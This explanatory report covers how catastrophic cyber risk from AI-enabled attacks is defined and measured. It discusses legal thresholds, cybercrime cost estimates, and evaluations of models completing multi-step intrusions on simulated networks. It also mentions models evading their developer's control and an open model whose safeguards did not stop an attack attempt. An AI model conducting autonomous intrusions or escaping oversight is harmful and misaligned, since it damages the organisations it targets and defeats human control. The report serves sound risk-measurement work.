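# Measuring catastrophic cyber risk from AI-enabled attacks

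## What a measure of catastrophic cyber risk has to combine

Catastrophic cyber risk is the possibility that an attack on computer systems, or a wave of such attacks, does far more damage than ordinary cybercrime. Examples include a blackout across several regions, or malicious software that disables hospitals and banks in many countries at once. The AI company Anthropic estimated in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that ordinary cybercrime costs around $500 billion a year worldwide, but acknowledged that the figure is hard to estimate. The threshold for catastrophe is a convention, and researchers set it at different levels.

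Language models that write code can now search software for flaws, build exploits for them, and carry an intrusion through many steps with little human help. Researchers, AI companies, governments and insurers all want to know how much danger this adds, but they have measured it in quite different ways, partly because they use "cyber risk" to mean different things. The term can refer to a score on a hacking test, an estimate of yearly losses or a simulated blackout.

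### The parts of an attack

An attack is a deliberate attempt to enter, disrupt or steal from a computer system without permission. Many attacks rely on a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw. Once the makers learn of a flaw, they can release a patch to fix it. A zero-day is a flaw they do not yet know about, so it has no patch. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, explains that the name refers to the zero days the makers have had to deal with the flaw. Many attacks need no zero-day, although zero-days attract most of the attention. For example, an employee may give away a password, or a company may never install a patch that came out months ago.

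One exploit is seldom enough to complete an attack. A gang that wants to hold a hospital's records to ransom has to find a way in, gain wider permissions, move from the first machine to the ones that store the records, and lock those records before anyone notices. Security specialists call this sequence a kill chain, and the attack fails if any necessary step fails.

Most people in the field use ATT&CK as a shared list of such steps. This free catalogue of attackers' behaviour, maintained by the non-profit MITRE, has two main levels. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at a given stage, such as first access to a network. A technique is a way of achieving it, such as a fraudulent email. In the main part of the catalogue, which covers business networks, MITRE's October *Updates* (2026) count 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. (Older texts give 14 tactics; MITRE's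 April *Updates* (2026) record the split of one of them, "Defense Evasion", in two.) The catalogue is useful for measurement because a tester can check, step by step, whether an AI model helps. New entries follow what attackers have already done, so it lags somewhat behind events. The October edition, for example, added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

### Who is attacking

The same exploit poses a different risk when used by a teenager than when used by an intelligence service. RAND's 2024 report sorted attacking operations into five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces these tiers. The figures for each tier are rough upper limits for a single operation.

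| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
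| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The tiers describe operations, so one group can appear in more than one row. A capable criminal gang that launches untargeted attacks is working at OC2 or below, even if it could do more by concentrating its effort. According to RAND, the leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The budgets can be misleading because, as RAND noted, one more operation costs a state that already owns the infrastructure far less than the whole effort would cost from scratch.

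RAND created the scale to work out how much security an AI company needs to protect its models from theft. Researchers who model AI-enabled attacks have since borrowed it, and it suits them fairly well, because a model's help to an attacker can naturally be described by how far up the scale it moves them. But while a model might do the work of ten skilled professionals, it does not give an attacker the legal protection, access to a country's communications network or infrastructure built up over decades that help define the top tiers. The experts RAND consulted also agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5.

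### A perfect exploit behind a locked door

Suppose a model can always write a working exploit for any flaw it encounters, but its developer lets only vetted defenders use it. How dangerous is the model?

The model's capability, meaning what it can do, is at the top of the scale. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success, volume or reach from using AI, compared with the same attacker without it. Here it is zero as long as the vetting holds. Likelihood is the probability of a harmful event over some period, usually a year. It has not risen, and it may have fallen if the defenders use the model to find and fix their own flaws. Severity, the size of the harm from one event or one year, stays roughly the same because a given blackout does as much harm as before. Risk combines likelihood with severity, so it is no higher than before and possibly lower. If the developer then published the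 model for anyone to download, nearly everything except its capability would change.

Ranking Anthropic's 2026 models by underlying ability alone would miss most of what separates them as sources of danger. In April the company announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for being unusually secure. Anthropic did not release the model generally, but gave access to its launch partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it released a restricted model, Mythos 5, alongside Fable 5, a version with guardrails that was available to everyone (Poireault, *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*, 2026). By October there were three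 tiers of access for vetted security professionals, while the models on general sale blocked most cyber work (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). In late November the company opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the US public sector (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026).

Real access controls can also fail. A vetted customer may turn out to be dishonest, or thieves may copy the model. Other developers also catch up, and Anthropic itself expected similar capabilities to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says that access controls might slow the spread of offensive capabilities but would probably not hold permanently. The zero in the thought experiment is therefore better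 treated as a small number that grows with time. Once comparable models are freely available, the marginal risk of another one (the risk it adds beyond that from tools attackers already have) may be slight even if its capability is alarming.

### From capability to damage

A full measure would have to follow the whole path from the model to the harm. That path has six links.

*What the model can do* depends partly on the tools and software around it. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that cyber risk increasingly depends on the full system: the model, its tools, its degree of autonomy and its "harness", the software that lets it run commands and keep track of a long task. Booz Allen sells cyber defence and has an interest in large estimates, but the point is sound. Testing a model without tools can understate what a well-equipped attacker could do with it.

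To account for who can use the model, a measure has to include the release condition (internal use, vetted customers, public access or downloadable weights), the strength of the guardrails, and the attacker tiers.

The measure has to include how often attacks happen. AI may bring in newcomers who could not have managed an attack before, or let existing gangs run more attacks at once. Frequency also depends on attackers' motives, which no test of a model measures.

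The measure has to include how often attacks succeed, which is harder to judge than it looks because an attack must complete every step of its kill chain. If an attack has five necessary steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, it succeeds about 33% of the time. A perfect exploit that makes one step certain raises that only to 41%, while help with all five steps would raise it far more.

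The damage from an attack often depends more on the target than on the quality of the exploit. A flaw in software that thousands of hospitals share does far more harm than the same flaw in one shop's computer.

*How defenders respond.* Defenders patch, disconnect machines, restore from backups and change their habits, which alters every other link. Responding also takes time. The National Academies observed that much of an attacker's work compresses easily into fewer and faster steps, whereas a defender who deploys a patch has to coordinate teams and systems and avoid breaking something.

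Existing measures fall into five families, and each picks up the path at a different place. Capability tests set a model hacking tasks, sometimes in a cyber range, which is a simulated network where nobody gets hurt; indices combine such results, often with other information, into a ranking. Expected-harm models estimate the average damage per year, broadly by multiplying attempts, chance of success and damage per success. In a scenario study, the researchers pick one disaster and trace its consequences in detail. Insurers use catastrophe models, which simulate a great many possible years in order to estimate how likely losses of each size are. Thresholds are levels of ability at which an AI company has promised to add safeguards. In rough outline, and with exceptions in every row, the coverage looks like this:

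| Family | Model's ability | Access | Attack frequency | Success | Damage | Defenders' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests and indices | Yes | Sometimes | No | In simulation | Rarely | Rarely |
| Expected-harm models | Input from tests | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, on average | Rarely |
| Scenario studies | Assumption | Assumption | Rarely | Assumption | Yes, for one event | Partly |
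| Insurance catastrophe models | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly insured losses | Partly |
| Company thresholds | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Rarely | In general terms | Through safeguards |

Researchers disagree about how much these gaps matter. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that company frameworks set thresholds for capabilities, which are only the source of risk, and never for the risk itself. A developer who does not measure risk cannot tell how much a safeguard reduces it. They propose estimating the harm from attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimating how AI changes the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success at each step and the damage. Experts use test results as key risk indicators, measurable quantities from which they infer the inputs that nobody can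 observe directly. Capability thresholds are useful because a company can test a capability before it decides whether to release a model, whereas the damage appears only after release. Murray and colleagues' approach covers far more of the path from capability to damage, but it relies on expert judgement for most of the links and has no separate term for defenders who change their behaviour once attacks increase.

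### Why the catastrophic end is the hardest part

Expected annual harm doesn't distinguish many smaller losses from a rare catastrophic one. A hundred attacks a year that cost $10 million each cause $1 billion in losses a year. A single event that costs $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening in any given year has the same expected annual cost, but it might bankrupt insurers that could absorb the smaller attacks.

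There are many records of small cyberattacks but almost none of catastrophic ones. If a catastrophe had a 5% chance of happening each year, there would still be more than a one-in-five chance of going thirty years without one, so a period that long without a catastrophe doesn't rule out a risk that high. This calculation also assumes that the risk stayed constant, which AI puts in doubt. There are even fewer records of harm that can be traced to AI, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their models difficult to validate. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an estimate based on detected attacks will be too low for the most capable attackers.

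Attackers also adapt, which makes the risk harder to measure. Unlike storms, they look for gaps in the defences they face. RAND listed 38 separate ways of stealing an AI model and warned that strong protection against one category leaves the others open. A success rate from last year's attacks depends on the defences in place at the time, and any estimate good enough for defenders to act on will start to go out of date when they act on it.

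When the National Academies commissioned the 2026 expert consultation, they took as given a "current lack of reliable metrics for cybersecurity", with or without AI. The experts added that AI-driven capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure them, and that no widely accepted framework exists for judging how well AI systems attack or defend, or for tracking how that changes. The consultation was rapid and by design offered no formal findings, so it cannot settle any particular number, but specialists are well placed to notice that their field has no agreed way to measure these capabilities. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported in the summer of 2026 that models were outgrowing the existing ways of measuring their hacking skills. US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking them.

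Even a perfect test of AI's ability would not show whether it helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers and system owners can use the same skill to find a flaw, and whoever finds it first has the advantage. In a survey of experts by the Institute for Security and Technology, which Cybersecurity Dive covered, more than eight in ten thought AI would "very likely" improve every kind of defensive work they were asked about, and 57% also thought it was helping attackers more in the near term. Both can be true if the balance shifts over time. Paul England, a co-author of the National Academies' consultation, seems to expect such a shift. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) quotes England calling the short-term outlook "concerning" and the longer-term one "cautiously optimistic". An estimate of what AI adds to cyber risk should therefore specify a date, since the same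 capability could raise the risk in one year and lower it a few years later.

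## What counts as catastrophic damage

Estimating the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe first requires deciding how much damage would qualify. Lawmakers in California and New York set the threshold at a billion dollars in damage from one incident, while OpenAI set it at hundreds of billions. A bad attack on one large manufacturer can cost more than a billion dollars, but no known cyberattack has cost anywhere near hundreds of billions. The threshold therefore largely determines whether catastrophes already happen occasionally or have yet to happen.

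### The legal definitions

In *California SB 53* (2025), the State of California defined "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. A frontier model here means one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

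- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts with no meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The cyberattack clause excludes attacks that humans supervise. Suppose a gang uses a model to break into a chain of hospitals and does $3 billion of damage, three times the cut-off. The attack would probably fall outside the clause if gang members chose the targets and approved each step, but it would probably count if they gave the model one instruction and left it to work unsupervised. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for common limits across AI companies, treats misuse as an AI system helping a human to cause harm. Much of what the proposal is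 meant to measure would not meet California's definition, however large the damage.

New York's legislators adopted a nearly identical definition when they amended the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

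The figures changed during drafting. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that a 2025 draft of SB 53 required harm to more than 100 people. New York's first version also started at 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The number of people was later halved while the dollar figure stayed the same, which suggests that negotiation shaped the result at least as much as calculation did. The two figures can't be combined. An attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold, though many people would call it worse than one that destroyed $1.1 billion of property and hurt nobody.

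### The companies' definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher threshold. It defines severe harm as an outcome in which thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or in which economic damage reaches "hundreds of billions of dollars". Economic damage is broader than property damage, so it clearly includes lost production. OpenAI chose a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

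OpenAI requires more than a large enough financial loss before it tracks a type of capability most closely. It asks whether the harm would be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI, and whether the harm would be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy. These conditions may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

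OpenAI has a second, lower threshold for meeting its legal obligations. The risks assessed under its *Frontier Governance Framework* include a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. This closely follows California's law, although the framework's summary mentions only deaths and the law also counts serious injuries. The framework's cyber category doesn't require the model to act alone, so it would cover the supervised hospital attack. OpenAI's other threshold is at least 200 times as high in dollar terms. The company acknowledges that its own definition of catastrophic risk may differ from the legal one.

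Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its cyber threshold at a model that gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it doesn't state how much harm is severe. For some other dangers, including biological weapons, it has a lower grade for harm that is "significant but not severe", again with no figure for the boundary between the two. It says that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Leaving out a number leaves Google free to respond to cases it didn't foresee, but outsiders can't check whether a model has crossed the threshold.

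The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" among the systemic risks that developers must assess and reduce. OpenAI wrote its cyber category partly to satisfy the Code, and that category includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors and helping them scale up their attacks. These descriptions also give no figure for money or deaths, and "large-scale" could mean one enormous attack or many moderate ones.

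Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) have used a benchmark of $100 billion, which *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes as a level at which some companies see a need for extra safeguards. This figure is easier to work with than OpenAI's "hundreds of billions", but that phrase, read literally, means at least $200 billion.

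None of these definitions includes a probability. California requires a "foreseeable and material" risk and OpenAI a plausible causal pathway, but an analyst can't tell whether a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $10 billion attack is enough. The definitions also differ in how much of the damage they attribute to AI. Suppose criminals could have done $8 billion of damage without AI, and did $10 billion with it. Google would count only the extra $2 billion, because it compares the harm with a baseline without generative AI. Under SB 53 the whole $10 billion seems to count if the model contributed materially.

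### Grading an attack afterwards

All these definitions are for forecasting damage before an attack. In Britain, the non-profit Cyber Monitoring Centre grades attacks after they happen, on a scale from one to five, with five the most severe. The grade is based on the total cost to the UK and the share of British organisations affected. The centre put the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in Category 3, with an estimated cost of £1.9 billion and more than 5,000 organisations affected. Earlier that year, it put the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op together in Category 2, with an estimated cost of £270 million to £440 million.

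The centre treated the attacks on the two retailers as one event because the same group claimed both, they came close together, and they used similar methods. That was a reasonable judgement, and anyone applying a single-incident rule will have to make a similar one. If an AI agent attacks 200 companies in a week and costs each of them $10 million, that could be counted as one $2 billion incident or as 200 incidents of $10 million each. SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so whether the law applies could depend on how the attacks are counted.

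Most of the Jaguar Land Rover estimate was lost production at the company and its suppliers. The total is well over $1 billion, but a court might not count lost production as "damage to, or loss of, property". California's definition of property includes intangible property but doesn't mention lost income. The attack happened before California passed the law, but a similar attack in the future could raise this question.

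### What the units leave out

If a ransomware gang shuts down a hospital group's computers for three weeks, the direct loss is the ransom and the cost of rebuilding the systems. The wider economic loss also includes suppliers' lost orders and the work missed by patients whose operations were postponed. This wider figure is closer to what society has lost, but analysts have to estimate most of it, and careful teams can get very different answers.

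The insured loss is the part of the loss that insurers pay. It tends to be better documented because claims are checked, but it excludes uninsured victims and losses above policy limits, so it may be low only because few victims had cover.

Deaths are hard to count because doctors may not be able to tell whether an attack caused them. If an ambulance has to drive to a hospital further away and the patient dies, the patient was already ill and might have died without the delay. The number of people affected is easier to establish, but it counts someone who waited an extra hour the same as someone who missed cancer treatment. Neither measure includes duration, which matters because a hospital can work from paper far more easily for a day than for three weeks. The state laws and OpenAI's framework have no cut-off for people affected or for duration, so a month without card payments would have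 to qualify through its cost or any deaths and injuries it caused.

None of these units measures espionage well. A spy who copies a company's designs or a ministry's messages may leave every computer working, and the damage may appear years later as a lost market or a lost negotiation. Lukosiute and colleagues left intellectual property losses and national security out of their estimate because they are hard to measure. California's rules for reporting "critical safety incidents" have a similar gap. Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model that is exceptionally good at hacking, the theft alone would not trigger that clause.

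Most of the figures also leave out loss of trust. People may stop using online banking after a large attack, or hide things from their doctors after medical records leak. Share prices are one of the few measures that put a monetary value on lost confidence, but California and New York both exclude falls in the value of equity. There are good reasons to exclude them, since share prices often recover and part of a fall reflects repair bills and lost sales that an analyst may already have counted. However, excluding them leaves little in the figures to represent trust.

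### The yearly cost of ordinary cybercrime

Most cybercrime consists of many thefts, frauds and extortion attempts, few of which are individually catastrophic. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 existing estimates of their total cost, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Some came from security vendors with a commercial interest in large numbers, and others used questionable methods.

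One estimate of the annual global cost of cyberattacks combines three sources. A US academic survey asked individuals what they had lost, and scaling the answers up to the whole world gave about $200 billion. A British government survey of businesses, also scaled up, gave another $200 billion in direct losses and the cost of responding to attacks. Global spending on cybersecurity added $100 billion. The total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* also gives $500 billion as a round figure.

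Anterola and colleagues call this triangulation, which may make the total sound firmer than it is. Triangulation usually means measuring the same thing in several ways, but here each source covers a different part of the total, so the sources can't be used to check one another. The scaling also assumes that losses in the rest of the world have roughly the same relation to national income as losses in the US and Britain. Lukosiute and colleagues call for data from more countries for this reason. The main advantage of the approach is that it uses direct surveys of victims, including those who had never gone to the police.

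The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in losses from 859,532 complaints in 2024, about a thirtieth of the global estimate. The gap is partly because the global estimate includes spending on protection such as antivirus software, which victims don't report, so the fairer comparison is with the $400 billion in losses and response costs. The FBI also hears mainly from Americans. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output, so its share of the $400 billion would be roughly $100 billion, still six times what victims reported. Under-reporting probably explains much of the remaining gap, along with response costs that people leave out of their complaints. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI figure as a lower bound on reported losses, and it would be a poor estimate of the total.

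They also warn against comparing the $500 billion directly with California's legal cut-off. The estimate covers a whole year and includes defence spending, whereas the cut-off counts property damage from a single incident. Including defence spending also means that if companies respond to AI by buying better protection, the measured cost of cybercrime could go up even if attacks fall slightly as a result.

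### Whether many small crimes can add up to a catastrophe

If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 20% increase adds $100 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that criminals could cause that increase by carrying out their existing kinds of attack more efficiently. A company that watches only for one spectacular attack might therefore miss the more likely way for its model to cause $100 billion of harm.

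The 20% figure depends heavily on the baseline. At the bottom of the interval, where cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, costs would have to double to add another $100 billion. At the top, a 10% rise would be enough. If the cut-off is $200 billion, as a literal reading of OpenAI's definition suggests, costs would have to rise 40% from the central estimate.

The simplest argument for counting diffuse crime as catastrophic is that victims lose the same money whether a thief robs a million people separately or brings down a bank. Lukosiute and colleagues add that the EU Code's wording could cover the scaling-up of many smaller attacks, although company frameworks usually focus on single events. OpenAI's position is less clear. Its framework lists a larger volume of existing attacks, which is cumulative harm, among the dangers of highly capable cyber models, but it also prioritises harms that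 are immediate or irreversible.

One counterargument is that a concentrated loss does damage that a scattered one doesn't. If a thousand hospitals lose their computers on the same day, there aren't enough specialists to repair them all, and neighbouring hospitals can't take the patients. The same thousand failures spread over a year would be bad but manageable. A dollar stolen is also not quite the same loss to society as a dollar of lost production, because theft, though harmful, moves money to someone else, while nobody gets back the output lost in a blackout.

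Total damage also depends on the number of years counted. Crime that costs $10 billion a year reaches $100 billion in a decade, and almost any widely used technology would look catastrophic over a long enough period. Email, for example, has presumably helped fraudsters steal enormous sums, but few people would call its invention a catastrophe.

Measurement is probably the most serious difficulty. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too poor to directly detect an incremental increase caused by AI. Their 90% interval is $900 billion wide, nine times the $100 billion rise used as the threshold. Even if researchers did find a rise, they would have to separate AI's share from the effects of everything else that changed that year, and account for any crimes that AI helped defenders prevent. A safeguard triggered only by an observed 20% rise in cybercrime might therefore never take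 effect.

That is a good reason not to use the total as a warning sign, but the losses are still real. It makes sense to count diffuse crime as a serious harm with its own threshold in dollars per year, and to report it separately from single events, because one combined number would hide the difference.

### A $10 billion attack and $10 billion of fraud

Suppose that malicious software built with an AI model spreads through a widely used program, destroys data and equipment worth $4 billion, and stops $6 billion of production, but kills nobody. The $10 billion total is close to the usual estimate for NotPetya, the destructive worm of 2017. In a separate year, scammers use the same model to defraud a million people of $10,000 each, which also comes to $10 billion.

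| Definition | Cut-off | $10 billion attack | $10 billion of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in a single incident | Yes, if the model acted without meaningful human oversight or evaded control | No |
| OpenAI, for legal compliance | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, in a single incident | Yes | Probably not |
| OpenAI, own definition of severe harm | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | No | No |
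| Google | No figure | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | Probably | Arguable |
| GovAI benchmark | $100 billion | No | No |
| Cyber Monitoring Centre | UK cost and share of organisations affected | Graded on the British part only | Not graded as one event |

The verdicts differ most clearly where the rule requires a single incident. Each fraud causes a hundred-thousandth of the damage needed to meet the legal threshold, so even a million of them don't qualify unless someone can show that they were part of one incident. A lawyer could argue that they were if one AI agent had carried out the whole campaign on a single instruction. California's clause on unsupervised conduct explicitly includes theft by false pretences.

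Under the EU Code, a million frauds are certainly large-scale, but talking someone into a bank transfer is hard to describe as a sophisticated cyber-attack. The frauds would be easier to classify if the scammers had also broken into their victims' accounts.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm and the GovAI benchmark agree in excluding both cases, but only because $10 billion is too small for either measure. At thirty times the size, the attack would cost $300 billion and meet both. The frauds would also pass $100 billion, but it is less clear that they would satisfy OpenAI's condition that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. Each victim would feel the loss at once, but the total would build up over months, giving banks and police time to respond. They would have some warning, since $300 billion would add 60% to the estimated yearly cost of cybercrime. The original $10 billion would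 add only 2%, which probably nobody could detect in the data.

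## Tests of what AI models can do in an attack

AI companies and government institutes test models' hacking skills with tasks that range from short puzzles to simulated company networks. During 2026 the leading models improved so quickly that scores on several established tests no longer separated them. It is still hard to work out what a high score means for a real organisation with staff monitoring its network.

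### Puzzles and known flaws

Capture-the-flag puzzles come from hacking competitions. The designer hides a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately weakened system, and the model has to break in and read it. Cybench is a widely used set of 40 professional-level puzzles from four competitions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a private set with four levels of difficulty. The easiest tasks suit a technical person with no security experience, and the hardest normally require ten years of it. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

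A puzzle tests one skill and is designed to have a solution. Other tests use flaws found in real software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes several of them. In CyberGym, the model gets descriptions of 1,507 historical vulnerabilities and has to write code that crashes the affected program. That is a fairly low bar, because not every crash lets an attacker take control of the machine. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model earns credit for each of 16 abilities it gains over the program, the highest of which is arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any code. ExploitGym has 898 flaws in a wider range of software and gives credit only for code execution.

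A few tests measure results in money, which brings them a little closer to the definitions of severity. BountyBench uses flaws for which companies paid rewards. Anthropic's SCONE-Bench uses 405 smart contracts (programs that control cryptocurrency) that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. Its main result is the amount stolen in simulation. But a reward reflects what a company will pay to learn about a flaw, and stolen cryptocurrency is only one kind of loss.

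Most of these tests give the model the flaw and ask for an exploit. Finding the flaw is a separate skill, and Epoch AI knew of no test of it in source code on which the best models weren't already scoring near the maximum. It looked instead at public records of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview to selected defenders, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for finding flaws, so much of the rise could come from more searching rather than greater skill. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The public evidence for a large improvement in 2026 is therefore much stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

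### The Last Ones

An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so testers also need to know whether a model can carry out the whole sequence. AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones" to test this. It simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over the network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps on its own, from exploring the network to taking full control of it.

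AISI records how many steps the model completes and whether it finishes all 32. Each run has a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The model gets a signal when it has succeeded, but not when it makes partial progress (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The step count allows comparison between models that all fail to finish, but it doesn't show why they fail. A model that stalls after step 11 may lack the hacking skill for step 12, or it may have lost track of a long plan.

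Until April 2026 no model had finished a run. The best until then, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview then finished 3 runs out of 10 and averaged 22 steps. At the end of April AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 2 out of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 finished runs out of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 out of 10 for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint also finished 3 out of 10 runs on "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck on that range's ordinary office computers.

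The newest results come from a July 2026 assessment by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two most reliable closed models finished 6 and 7 runs out of 10, and the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that its developer was about to release for anyone to download, finished one run and averaged 17 steps. The best downloadable model of the previous month, GLM-5.2, had averaged 11. Kimi K3's one completed run matters more for risk than its low score suggests, because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack and its developer can't withdraw the model once people have downloaded it.

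### How little ten runs settle

If a model has a fixed probability *p* of finishing the range in any one run, the chance of exactly *k* completions in ten runs is C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* runs succeed. The lower end of an exact 95% interval for *p* is the value at which *k* or more completions would happen 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the value at which *k* or fewer would. With no completions, the lower end is zero.

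| Model | Reported | Completions | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Most reliable closed model | July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

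The intervals are very wide. A model with a 30% chance of finishing would still fail all ten runs about 3% of the time, so zero completions doesn't show that a model can't finish. GPT-5.5 finished 2 runs and the newer Mythos Preview finished 6. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that big would appear about 17% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small counts. Kimi K3 finished 1 run and the best closed model finished 7, which is stronger evidence of a difference, since the same test gives about 2%. The average number of steps adds to that evidence because it also reflects partial progress in each run.

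More runs would narrow the interval, and they aren't always expensive. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so a hundred runs would cost about $8,500. If the model completed 60 of them, the interval would be 50% to 70%. That would still be the success rate on one simulated network. AISI had only two such networks in May, and repeating runs on them can't show how a model would do on a network with a different layout.

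An attacker who can make several attempts also has a higher chance of succeeding than the single-run rate. With a 20% chance per run and ten independent attempts, at least one would succeed 89% of the time. Attempts against a real company wouldn't be independent, because a failed one might alert the defenders. OpenAI has 15 ranges of its own and reports whether a model solves each one at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance per attempt would pass a range 56% of the time, so OpenAI's pass rates aren't directly comparable with AISI's completion rates.

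### Why the score depends on the computing budget

No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have reported that no model could complete the attack.

The same thing happens on shorter tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An agent uses tokens to try things, read the results and recover from mistakes, and a long task involves more of all three. AISI found that the tokens needed grow as a power of the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that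 takes twice as long therefore needs between about 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions, so any fixed budget excludes the longest tasks first.

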